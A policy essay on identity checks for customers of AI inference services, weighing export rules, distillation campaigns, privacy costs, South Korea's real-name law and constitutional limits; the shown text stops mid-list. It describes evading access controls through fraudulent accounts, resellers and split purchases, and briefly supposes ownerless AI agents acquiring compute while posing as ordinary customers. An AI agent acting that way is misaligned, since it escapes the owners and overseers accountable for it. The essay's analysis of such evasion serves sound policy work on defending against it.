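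The guidelines contain Commerce's clearest statement on inference in any of these measures. In them, Commerce distinguishes API access to a model from IaaS for inference, which also supports the narrow reading of the 2024 proposal. The same bureau published the proposal a year earlier, but the guidelines are limited evidence of what it covers because they belong to a different regulation and the proposal has its own definition of IaaS. They are also too closely tied to a rescinded rule for anyone to rely on them as permission.

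The guidelines also required operators to replace open-ended access with a narrow API, such as one that allowed only inference or fine-tuning, if someone could extract a controlled model's weights through the connection within six months. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave and keep records of how people used the service. These measures were meant to prevent theft of the model, and the API was acceptable because customers could use the model through it without obtaining the weights.

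### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, the US government went further than any of these rules by ordering Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an export control directive. Anthropic responded by suspending access to both models for everyone, including Americans. Access was later restored.

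A narrower suspension would have been difficult because an inference seller's ordinary records don't show a customer's nationality. An IP address gives a rough location, and a payment card may show which country's bank issued it. Under an order barring foreign nationals, blocking foreign IP addresses would wrongly cut off an American in Lyon and leave a French student in Boston with access.

Suppose a seller has a million customers in the United States and 5 percent of them are foreign nationals. Blocking every foreign address would still leave 50,000 people with access that the order forbids. The seller could ask customers their nationality, but some would lie, and it could not find out which ones without checking documents. If it has to comply within days, switching off the model for everyone is the only method certain to work.

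Business accounts make the problem worse because a company's place of incorporation doesn't reveal the nationalities of its employees or of the people who use apps it builds on the model. An American hospital, for example, might give a thousand staff access to a model through one account. Anthropic could verify the hospital and still not know the nationality of the nurse who typed a question. The hospital would have to check its staff, and a model router would have to pass the same requirement on to all its customers.

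US export law already poses a similar problem of identifying who receives technology. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, though permanent residents are exempt. Laboratories and chip companies therefore check the immigration status of employees who will see the material. They usually know their employees' names and have seen their documents, whereas a company that sells inference to customers it hasn't identified lacks this information.

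The directive is also hard to reconcile with Commerce's older position that remote use of hosted software was not an export if the user received no program, code or controlled technology. Fable 5's API customers did not receive its weights. The government might argue that the models' answers could contain controlled technology, or that it can restrict the use of a dangerous model without treating each answer as an export. Either argument would extend export controls well beyond the sale and rental of chips, possibly to customers who spent only a few dollars.

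The directive stopped access quickly because Anthropic controlled the models, but it failed to separate foreign users from Americans, who lost access too. Identity checks already in place could have allowed a more selective response, but only if they recorded nationality and covered the people behind business accounts. The 2024 proposal would not reliably do either. Its minimum list of customer data includes an address but not citizenship, and its rules let providers exempt people in the United States regardless of nationality.

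### Weights that anyone can download

A similar order would be much less effective for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. If ten American companies and five foreign ones sold access to the model, the government would have to order all ten American companies to stop, and customers could still move to the foreign ones. The foreign hosts might need American chips, but a customer with an ordinary account would use far too little computing power to reach the threshold in the remote-access rule.

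The Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Weights that anyone can download and pass on appear to meet this test, but calling a model "open" is not enough by itself. It is less certain whether weights count as published if the developer makes each user apply for access or forbids them to share the files.

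The AI Diffusion Rule took the same approach. Its control on model weights did not cover published models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said in the data center guidelines that they did not apply to the intentional publication of weights, data or code. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, closed models no longer have their own category either.

Export controls still apply to the chips that run an open-weight model. If a data center in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, it needs a license whether the company uses them for a secret model or an open-weight one. Commerce can therefore restrict large-scale use of an open-weight model by restricting the hardware. Hardware restrictions do not identify small-scale users, though, and someone who has downloaded the weights and owns a suitable machine does not need an account with anyone.

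## How inference customers could be identified, and what that would catch

Neither the 2024 proposal nor the export controls would identify most people who buy tokens. To identify them, legislators would have to write a rule for sellers of inference and decide which accounts to check and which company keeps the results.

| Design | What triggers the duty | Who holds the data | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
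| Identify every account | A customer opens an account | The host or router that sells to the customer | People who use someone else's account or an app built on it |
| Identify above a threshold | A customer reaches a set amount of spending or tokens | The same seller, but only for large customers | Small attackers, and large buyers who divide their purchases |
| Identify for the most capable models | A customer asks for a listed model | The seller of that model | Misuse of any model not on the list |
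| Keep payment and access records without checking documents | A customer pays or connects | The seller, until an investigator asks | The real name of a customer who gave a false one |
| Pass identity from router to host | A router forwards a request | The router, the host or both | Users of apps built on the router |

None of these designs covers foreign hosts beyond the law's reach, or people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

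### Checking every account, or only the large ones

Under a duty to check every account, the seller would run something like the 2024 proposal's customer identification program before issuing an API key. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists authenticated accounts and request logs among twenty ways to govern AI at the point of use. Ansari rates the technology as deployable now because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all have some version of it, but distinguishes it from full regulatory KYC.

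Ansari also assessed the mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of capability and four roles, such as end user or deployer. Ansari rated it adequate against two, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two. It did not apply to the other six. None of the twenty mechanisms was rated adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

Ansari points out that KYC for training usually concerns large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, while an inference seller receives many small requests, often written by software. A check at sign-up establishes who received the API key, but someone else may use it later.

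A threshold would exempt small customers from KYC. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that US providers add up each customer's chip-hours, convert them into operations and start KYC before the total reaches the amount used to train a model like GPT-4. Providers would then verify the company and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing power is for and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The proposal excludes inference, though the paper mentions oversight of it as a possible future tool.

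Heim and Egan (2023) went a little further in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to Commerce. They wanted the scheme to monitor large-scale deployment as well as training, and they used "IaaS" to mean any remote access to controlled AI chips, whatever the service model. But they supported a threshold of 10^26 operations, which a customer of the 37-billion-parameter model would reach only after spending about $2.7 billion on tokens.

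Below the threshold, they suggested that Commerce collect figures every six months on how much computing power customers in each region buy. One of their concerns was that Chinese developers might send smaller jobs to American clouds to free their own chips for training. Those jobs could include inference, but regional totals would not identify individual customers.

A threshold for inference would have to be much lower. Suppose a law required an identity check once a customer spent $1,000 in a month, which buys 500 million tokens at $2 per million. An attacker who used 50 million tokens to look for security flaws would spend $100 and never face a check. Someone buying 10 billion tokens for distillation would spend $20,000, but could avoid the check by splitting the purchase among 21 accounts.

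Banks call this structuring. When they had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments between days or accounts to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually made that a crime. Egan and Heim propose that providers look for single buyers using several accounts and share information about them, as far as antitrust law allows. Heim and Egan suggested using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find customers they have in common without revealing the others.

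But the companies can link a customer's accounts only if their records share a matching detail, and a customer can give each host a different email address. Enforcing a threshold across several hosts would require reliably identifying customers below it, which is the burden the threshold was meant to avoid.

### Checking access to the most capable models

Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, includes an early proposal that explicitly covers people who use a model. Microsoft wanted governments to license highly capable models and the data centers that run them. Developers would have to "know the cloud" where they deploy a model. In some cases, such as sensitive uses, the cloud operator would also have to know the customers accessing the model.

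Microsoft did not specify who should collect and keep the customer data. It sold access to GPT-4 from its own cloud, so it already had a direct relationship with those customers. Where a host and a router stand between the model's developer and the customer, a law based on Microsoft's proposal would have to assign the duty to one of them.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests KYC-style vetting of users who want a model with dual-use capabilities, which can help with both legitimate and harmful work. The developer would first decide which uses justify access, then review applicants, who might have to show government-issued identification. The review would cover purpose as well as identity, since an applicant could prove who they are and still have no good reason to use the model.

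The developer of a closed model can impose such checks through its contracts. For an open-weight model, the law would have to place the duty on every host and specify whether that duty covers modified copies. It would also need a way to measure capability. Microsoft suggested starting with the computing power used in training and then moving to tests of what models can do. Even good tests could miss some capabilities because, as Ansari notes, a modest model can become much more capable when developers give it tools and memory or let it make repeated attempts.

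### Keeping records and passing identity along

A law could instead require hosts to keep the payment and access records they already create. A host could then tell an investigator which card paid for an account and which IP addresses used it, without having to ask customers for a passport. The law would mainly need to set how long hosts keep these records. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep less. An investigator who learned of an attack after three months might find nothing in those logs. Payment and access records need not include prompts, so the law could make hosts keep these records longer without making them keep prompts longer.

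The host's records are of limited use when requests come through a router. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a similar arrangement inside a financial services company. Employees and applications use internal credentials to send requests to a gateway, which calls the AI vendor with a separate credential that they never see. The gateway records which user or application sent each request, so it can trace requests even when the vendor cannot.

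A pass-through rule could require a public router to attach a customer-specific code to each request. The host could then block one abusive customer without cutting off the whole router, and an investigator could ask the router for the name behind the code. The router could instead send the customer's verified name, but then every host that served the customer would hold a copy. Both versions depend on the router being honest, and neither would identify the 5,000 people using a chatbot built by the router's customer.

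### Whom companies and Chinese law already ask

OpenAI introduced an identity check for API customers in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), organizations that completed it gained access to advanced models and additional capabilities. The check is company policy and does not cover every customer. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may require verification before an organization can use certain products, features, models or programs. Customers who fail keep the access they already have.

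OpenAI may verify the business, an individual or both, depending on what the customer wants to use. A business may have to supply its registered name and address, official documents, a tax or registration number and information about its intended use. An individual needs a physical government-issued document and may have to take a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organization. Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), a Chinese article on tighter identity checks, described a looser limit in June, under which each document could verify one organization every 90 days.

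Anthropic's checks are also selective. *Identity verification on Claude* describes a rollout for "a few use cases", in which the company asks users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user shows a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Huxiu reports that Anthropic emailed users on 10 June 2026 about a new privacy policy, effective 8 July, under which it could ask for proof of age or identity in certain circumstances. This consumer policy did not apply to business customers, including many API customers, because they have separate commercial terms.

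Since January 2023, China has required providers of "deep synthesis" services, which cover AI-generated text, images and sound, to verify users' real identities by law, for example through a mobile phone number or identity card number. Providers must not let unverified users publish information through the service. A phone number helps verify identity in China because carriers must register each one to a named person.

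In April 2023, a draft of China's separate rules on generative AI repeated the real-name requirement. The final version, in force since August 2023, dropped the requirement, although it expressly covers services that companies provide through an API. Both sets of rules concern services inside China, so an American who buys tokens from a Chinese company's overseas platform may not face the same check.

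### What the distillation campaigns involved

The most detailed public evidence on false accounts comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which reported that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers used services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

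That averages about 670 exchanges per account. If each exchange used 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the average account would have spent about $2.30 at the illustrative prices used earlier. Even if each exchange cost fifty times as much, the average would be under $120. A monthly threshold of $1,000 would therefore have missed most of these accounts unless the seller could tell they belonged together.

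Anthropic worked out who was behind the accounts, apparently without identity documents. It connected accounts through shared payment methods, synchronized timing, IP addresses and request metadata. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in making these claims, but it gives enough detail to show that ordinary records can be very useful for identifying customers.

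Other American developers reported similar problems in February. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

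In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made wider allegations, accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used developers' own APIs, cloud providers, aggregators that hide users' metadata, and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They say the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams.

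The agencies' dates are not entirely reliable. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. Their overall account still agrees with what the developers reported.

The later entries are the most useful for judging identity checks. The agencies accuse StepFun of distilling several GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026, and Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. OpenAI had been verifying organizations since April 2025, so its checks evidently did not stop distillation. This doesn't show that the checks had no effect, because OpenAI did not require them for everything and some traffic went through other sellers. Nobody has published figures on how much distillation there would have been without the checks.

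The agencies recommend three immediate actions, none of which involves checking customers' documents: detecting suspicious activity, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies. Pooling data from model developers, cloud providers and aggregators could reveal a distillation campaign that looks like ordinary use to each one alone.

Distillation is also a weaker reason to identify customers of open-weight models, since many licenses allow it and anyone can download the weights. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could have run on its own chips without an account with any provider.

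### Who could avoid a check

A document check shows that someone presented an acceptable document, but the person it names may have lent, sold or lost their identity. Document scans are also easier to find since a September 2026 breach put those of more than 150 million people up for sale, as *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports. A live selfie makes a stolen scan less useful but doesn't stop a willing accomplice. *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that US agencies and Congress are moving toward cryptographic identity, partly because of AI fraud. But OpenAI and Anthropic still accept only physical documents, not mobile driver's licenses.

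Resold access is harder to address because the account holder may be genuine. A reseller passes the identity check, then lets other people send requests through its account. The seller can forbid this, and unusual traffic may reveal it, but a legitimate app with thousands of users also produces varied traffic through one key. A pass-through rule would help with honest routers, but a reseller that exists to hide its customers would not comply.

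A customer whom one provider refuses can also divide their use among other providers or countries, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The developer of a closed model decides which companies may sell it and can require all of them to check customers. But a foreign host can offer an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and customers get the same model whether or not the host checks their identity.

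People who host a model themselves have no inference seller to identify them. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people will continue to buy tokens, but smaller models run on a good personal computer. A rule on inference would therefore push some users toward rented servers, which the proposal already covers, and others toward their own computers, which no account-based rule covers.

### When the customer is an AI agent

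All these designs assume that the customer is a person or a company, but an AI agent with an API key and a source of money can buy tokens too. In the simplest case, its owner opens the account and the agent spends from it. An identity check then reveals the owner, who can switch the agent off or explain what it was doing, though they may not have known about a particular purchase. If a company runs 500 agents from one account, the seller would also need the company's logs to learn which agent sent a request.

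A spending threshold could easily miss a single agent. Even one that processed 100 tokens per second without stopping would spend only about $520 a month, well below a threshold of $1,000.

Identifying who is responsible for an agent is harder when it has no effective owner. The person who started it may have lost control of it or used a false name. An agent could not, on its own, honestly pass a check that requires a physical document and a live face. It could still use an account that a person had already verified, or buy from a seller that asks only for payment. Checking every customer would therefore keep some ownerless agents away from the hosts that do it, but it would not show who was responsible for the rest.

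Egan and Heim anticipated part of this in 2023. They imagined a model that spreads like a computer worm and tries to acquire more computing power. They wanted providers to make sure that anyone buying computing power is a legitimate legal entity. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents taking economically significant actions register under a new legal form, the "A-corp", and present credentials when they transact. Businesses would have to verify those credentials, while people acting for themselves would face no new checks. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

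Registration would let honest operators show that someone answers for an agent. But a host that receives only text and a key may not know whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent sent the request, so an unregistered agent could pass as any other customer. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes a September hearing by US lawmakers on agents that make payments, which raise similar questions about who sent the agent and who takes responsibility for it. A bank usually has two named accounts to start from, but an inference host may have only an email address and a prepaid balance.

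### Whether an imperfect check is worth having

Supporters of identity checks can fairly reply that nearly every security measure can be evaded. Didit, which sells identity verification, concedes that a determined buyer can find verified accounts on gray markets or go through legitimate customers. But it argues that a check still raises the price of a false account from almost nothing and makes networks of accounts easier to trace. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* gives similar reasons for OpenAI's policy, including blocking developers from hostile countries and tying each developer to one organization.

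Identity checks would raise costs most for people who need many accounts. If a verified account cost $20 on the gray market, 24,000 of them would cost $480,000, and the buyer would have to replace any that the AI provider banned. But Anthropic reports that Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Five hundred would cost $10,000, which is little for an AI developer. A criminal looking for flaws in one company's software needs only one account, which would cost $20. Checks would therefore be most useful against people who abuse free credit or open accounts in bulk for small profits.

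Identity checks deter misuse only if the customer expects consequences. An American student who has shown a driver's license may well hesitate before asking a model to help break into a school's network. An employee of a Chinese AI company has little to fear from a US prosecutor, and even less if the account is in someone else's name. Sellers also need an incentive to comply. Egan and Heim recall that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Reporting then rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid it.

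The best argument for identifying customers is that it helps investigators trace attackers, since they can question the person whose real name is on an account even if someone else used it. But Anthropic's investigations suggest that payment and access records can provide much of the information needed to trace them. Identity documents would help most when a careful attacker leaves few other traces, though such an attacker is also more likely to use a borrowed identity.

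The case for document checks is therefore reasonable for the most capable closed models, where the developer controls every authorized route to the model and can refuse access. It is much weaker for a widely available open-weight model. Requiring US hosts of such a model to keep payment and access records would give investigators a starting point, and would give customers less reason to switch to a foreign host than having to show a passport would.

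## What it would cost in privacy

Connection logs usually show more about someone who buys inference than about someone who rents a server. A person renting a server may sign in only to maintain it, while a person using a model through an API may query it whenever they have a question. The times of those requests then show their daily routine, and the IP addresses may show whether they were at home, at work or in a hospital.

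Prompts are even more revealing. People paste in blood test results, letters to their lawyers, draft speeches and unreleased product plans. The 2024 proposal would not require anyone to keep prompts, and it probably does not cover companies that sell only tokens. But if Commerce or Congress placed the same duties on inference hosts, a host that stored prompts would hold them alongside customers' verified names. A question about the side effects of an HIV drug reveals little when stored under a random key, but it becomes close to a medical record if the host can match its timestamp to an access log and the log to a passport.

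### The records and who could obtain them

One stated purpose of the proposed rule, in AGORA's copy, is to "facilitate law enforcement requests" for customer records. Providers would have to prevent third parties from accessing the records unless the access is lawful, so they could still disclose them in response to any valid subpoena, court order or warrant. The proposed rule's definition of a customer identification program (CIP) includes how a provider tells customers about the disclosure of their data, but the section on what a CIP must contain doesn't require such a notice.

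US investigators usually obtain records from online companies under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. They need only a subpoena, which generally does not require a judge's approval, to get basic subscriber information, including the customer's name and address, session times, network addresses, and "means and source of payment". The 2024 proposal would make providers collect nearly the same items, and its list uses the same phrase about payment. Most of the data collected would therefore be in the category that the Act protects least.

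| Data about an inference customer | Would the proposal's duties create it? | Usual process for US investigators | Would a host that keeps no prompts have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP addresses and access times | Yes | Subpoena | Yes |
| Copy or description of an identity document | Yes, if the host checks documents | Court order based on specific facts | Yes |
| Models called and tokens used | No, but the host needs them for billing | Court order based on specific facts | Yes |
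| Prompts and answers | No | Warrant | No, except while it processes a request |

The Act covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which seems to describe an inference host, though Congress passed it in 1986 without language models in mind. Private litigants can also subpoena customer records in civil cases. The Commerce Department would routinely receive customers' names only in reports on AI model training.

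The log could become very long. The two-year retention period would start only when an account closes or falls out of use, so if someone used a host for five years, the oldest entries would be seven years old before the host could delete them. It is unclear whether an "access" to the account means every API request or only each sign-in. This matters greatly for inference, and a final rule could limit the log to sign-ins.

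A host such as Genesis Cloud, which keeps prompts only in memory while it processes them, could not give investigators past prompts even with a warrant. But a court can make a company keep data it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve its models' outputs, including those of many API customers. The order did not affect API customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data, and the obligation ended that September.

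### Why Americans would have to provide data

A provider would have to ask every customer whether they are a US person, because the proposal exempts US persons only after the provider has established that they are. If a provider had a million customers and 800,000 were US persons, it would need information about all one million to find the 200,000 whose identities it had to verify.

Americans could get less protection for that information than foreigners. Once a provider determines that an account belongs wholly to US persons, the rest of the rule no longer applies to it, including the duties to encrypt records and limit access to them. Other privacy laws might still apply. Commerce asked whether it should require providers to securely delete these customers' data. The case for requiring deletion is strong for inference, because most of the people checked might be people the rule isn't aimed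 at.

Foreign customers would raise a different legal problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it tried to make the proposal consistent with laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, "either because the specific information requested is not protected" or because exemptions apply. The first reason is weak, because European law treats names and home addresses as personal data, and usually IP addresses too. The preamble does not identify the exemptions. The European regulation lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member-state law, so a host would need another justification.

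In a letter with other trade associations, SIIA (2024) warned that the CIP's effects on privacy could erode foreign customers' trust in American providers. The associations preferred the proposal's alternative, in which a provider watches for signs of abuse instead of checking identities. That may well be better for privacy when customers rent servers, but it could be worse when they buy inference, because the most obvious way to look for abuse is to scan their prompts.

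### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, large South Korean websites had to verify people's identities before letting them post on public message boards. Users could still appear under nicknames, but the site had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea, the rule at first covered portals and sites for user-made content with at least 300,000 daily users, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of websites covered rose from 37 to 153. Most of them paid credit-rating agencies to check users' names against details such as their resident registration numbers, South Korea's national ID numbers.

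The law was meant to reduce abuse, and the evidence that it did is mixed. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), measured the share of posts on two political forums that contained any of 34 swear words. On the forum where people used nicknames, the share fell from 5.16 percent in the 60 days before the law to 3.71 percent in the 60 days after. Over the same period in 2006, it had risen from 5.95 to 6.68 percent. On the other forum, run by a newspaper that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed.

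This looks like a real improvement, but it is hard to attribute to identification. Cho and Kim note that most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up before the law took effect, so existing users did not have to do anything new. Publicity about the law may have made people more careful, or something else may have changed that summer. The results for individuals are also puzzling. Frequent posters accounted for most of the overall fall, yet among people who had sworn before the law, frequent posters became more likely to swear again.

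Woo, Nah and Choi, in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (2010), found less abuse in replies on a community site after the real-name system began, but no less in original posts. People also wrote fewer posts and replies, deleted more of them, and posted from fewer IP addresses. Cho and Kim criticize that study for covering only ten days on each side of the change. On the nickname forum they studied, the average fell from 462 to 388 posts a day in the first three weeks, but they found no lasting decline. According to Poynter (2012), which quotes TechCrunch, a study by the Korean regulator found malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percent.

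In July 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of the Korean sites Nate and Cyworld. AP's *SKorea* (2011) reports that the data included names, passwords, phone numbers and national identification numbers. The government soon reaffirmed its plans to abolish the identity-verification rule. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for Internet users* argues that the rule made the breach worse. That may be only partly fair, since many sites collected identification numbers before the law required verification, but the law gave them a reason to keep identity records.

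The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule on 23 August 2012. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim. But it found that police could often trace offenders through IP addresses, and that the regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts. It thought users would keep quiet because they could not be sure which posts were illegal. Foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no registration number could not post under the usual method. The court also cited the risk of leaks and said the rule treated citizens as potential wrongdoers.

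The court was less hostile to identity checks in later decisions. In its *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Telecommunications Services* (2019), it upheld checks on new mobile phone customers, reasoning that customers prove their identity before making any calls, so the check does not reveal whom they talk to or what they say. Two justices dissented, arguing that the possibility of tracing calls was enough to discourage people from subscribing. The court did strike down real-name checks on news sites in its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021).

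An identity check on a new inference customer is closer to the check for a phone contract, since it comes before the first prompt and prompts are usually private. But the 2024 proposal would also require a continuing access log, and a host may keep the prompts. The comparison therefore fits a host much better if it stores neither prompts nor the time of every request.

### Leaks of identity documents

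On 1 September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal website called Nexus was offering more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driver's licenses. Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, searched Nexus for friends and relatives with their permission. He found the licenses of nine people who had been traveling on or near the dates in the image files, several of whom had rented cars from Hertz. He traced the scans to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for businesses such as car rental firms and cannabis shops. The number of licenses for sale grew by nearly 400,000 in a day, which suggests that the thieves still had access.

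IDScan posted a notice on 4 September saying that someone may have copied names and identification numbers from its cloud accounts. Smalley (2026) reports in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that the page told search engines not to list it. The company later told state authorities that hackers had stolen at least 13 to 15 million licenses, according to Whittaker (2026) in *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*. A filing described by Gonzales (2026) in *IDScan Breach Filing* lists 13 million people. The 153 million figure in Smalley's title is the seller's count of scans, and one person may have several, so it does not establish the number of victims. The company's investigation was still under way when it gave its estimate of stolen licenses.

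Breaches of identity data are common enough that a rule on inference should assume some will happen. *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (Paganini, 2026) summarizes a list of 88 incidents since 2011 in which data collected for identity or age checks leaked or went on sale. In 41 of them, the data included documents, selfies, fingerprints or similar material. In one, about 70,000 government IDs belonging to users of the chat service Discord leaked through a support contractor.

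Mysterium VPN, which compiled the list, sells a privacy product, and some entries are less serious or less certain than others. Persona, the contractor that holds identity documents for Anthropic, is listed for exposing its website's configuration, not for losing customers' documents. IDMerit is also listed, but it disputes a report that it exposed a billion records, according to Biometric Update's *IDMerit disputes report of 1B records exposed in unsecured ID verification database*.

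When almost a million passports leaked from identity checks for cannabis dispensaries, the security researcher Bruce Schneier pointed out that a low-value check had put a high-value document at risk (Schneier (2026), in *One Million Passports Leaked Online*). A passport check for a $35 inference account would have the same problem. The 2024 proposal lets a provider keep either a copy or a description of a document, so a host could record that it had checked a Brazilian passport on a certain date and then delete the image. A final rule could reduce the risk by requiring this, with little change to the proposal.

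### Whether people would ask fewer questions

The best-known evidence on how surveillance affects people's reading comes from studies of Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013 about how much internet data the US National Security Agency collected. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects and found that they fell by nearly 30 percent after the revelations. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners and found that searches fell most for terms people had rated as both personally sensitive and likely to get them in trouble with the government.

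Both studies measured reactions to dramatic news, and an identity check at sign-up might have a much smaller effect. News about terrorism could also explain some of the change on Wikipedia. On the other hand, the Wikipedia readers had not had to prove their identity, and they were reading articles that millions of others read, whereas a prompt can describe the user's own situation in detail.

There seems to be no comparable study of identity checks on AI services. A host could run one fairly easily by introducing checks in stages and comparing customers it had checked with those it had not yet checked. It could measure how many leave and how often the rest ask about health, law or politics. But the host would have to classify prompts to track those topics, which would itself reduce customers' privacy.

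### The constitutional arguments

Americans have a First Amendment right to speak anonymously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. *Lamont* is arguably closer to identity checks on AI customers, because it concerned what people receive and their fear of being on a list. Someone who wants a model's help with a pamphlet, or to read its account of a banned movement, could cite both cases.

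The government could reply that a host's customer file is not public, and that Americans already identify themselves to banks without losing the right to speak. It could add that the rule applies to every prompt, whatever its subject. Courts usually review rules that do not depend on content under intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test that requires the government to show an important interest and not burden much more speech than necessary. Foreigners abroad would have little protection, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating overseas have no First Amendment rights. But sorting foreign customers from American ones also burdens Americans, who could sue.

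*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) helps the government. The Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see much of this material, but the majority treated the burden on adults as incidental to keeping the material from children, and applied intermediate scrutiny. An identity check is therefore not unconstitutional merely because adults must pass it before reaching lawful speech.

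However, the ruling does not go far enough to support a rule on inference. It rests on the states' long-standing power to keep sexual material from minors, and there is no similar tradition of keeping general information from unidentified adults. The Texas law also forbids companies from keeping the identifying information, while the 2024 proposal would require them to keep it for years. A check limited to the most capable models would probably have a better chance in court than one covering every account, because it would burden less speech for the same security purpose.

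The government has a strong Fourth Amendment position on names and payment details. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records, and it had already upheld the federal law requiring banks to keep them. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this principle by requiring a warrant for a week of a phone's location history, which people reveal just by carrying a phone. A customer could argue that several years of timestamped IP addresses are similar, but lower courts have mostly refused to extend *Carpenter* to IP addresses. Customers have a stronger claim to privacy in their prompts, because a private conversation with a model is more like email than a bank statement, and a federal appeals court required a warrant for stored email in 2010.

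### The limit in the emergency powers statute

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute that the proposal relies on, may be a greater obstacle than the Constitution. CCIA invoked the Act's exemption for informational materials, which bars the President from regulating their import or export even "indirectly".

Commerce has lost on this exemption before. In 2020 it used the same statute to ban services that TikTok needed in the United States, including hosting and content delivery. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban, finding that it probably regulated informational materials indirectly, even though Commerce had aimed it at business transactions.

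An identity check is much milder than the TikTok ban, but the exemption covers regulation as well as prohibition, and a customer who refuses the check gets no text. The government's best reply is that the statute also lets the President require people to keep records of the transactions it covers. That power would more easily support a requirement to keep existing payment records than a requirement to refuse service to anyone without a passport. Congress could avoid the statutory dispute by passing a separate law on inference, but the constitutional arguments would remain.

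### Proving one fact without giving a name

An anonymous credential lets people prove something about themselves without revealing who they are. Suppose an inference host needs to know only that a bank has checked a customer's passport and found no match on the Treasury's sanctions list. The blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in 1982, offers a simple way to do this:

1. The customer shows the bank a passport, and the bank checks it and searches the sanctions list.
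2. The customer's device picks a random serial number, disguises it using a second secret number, and sends the result to the bank.
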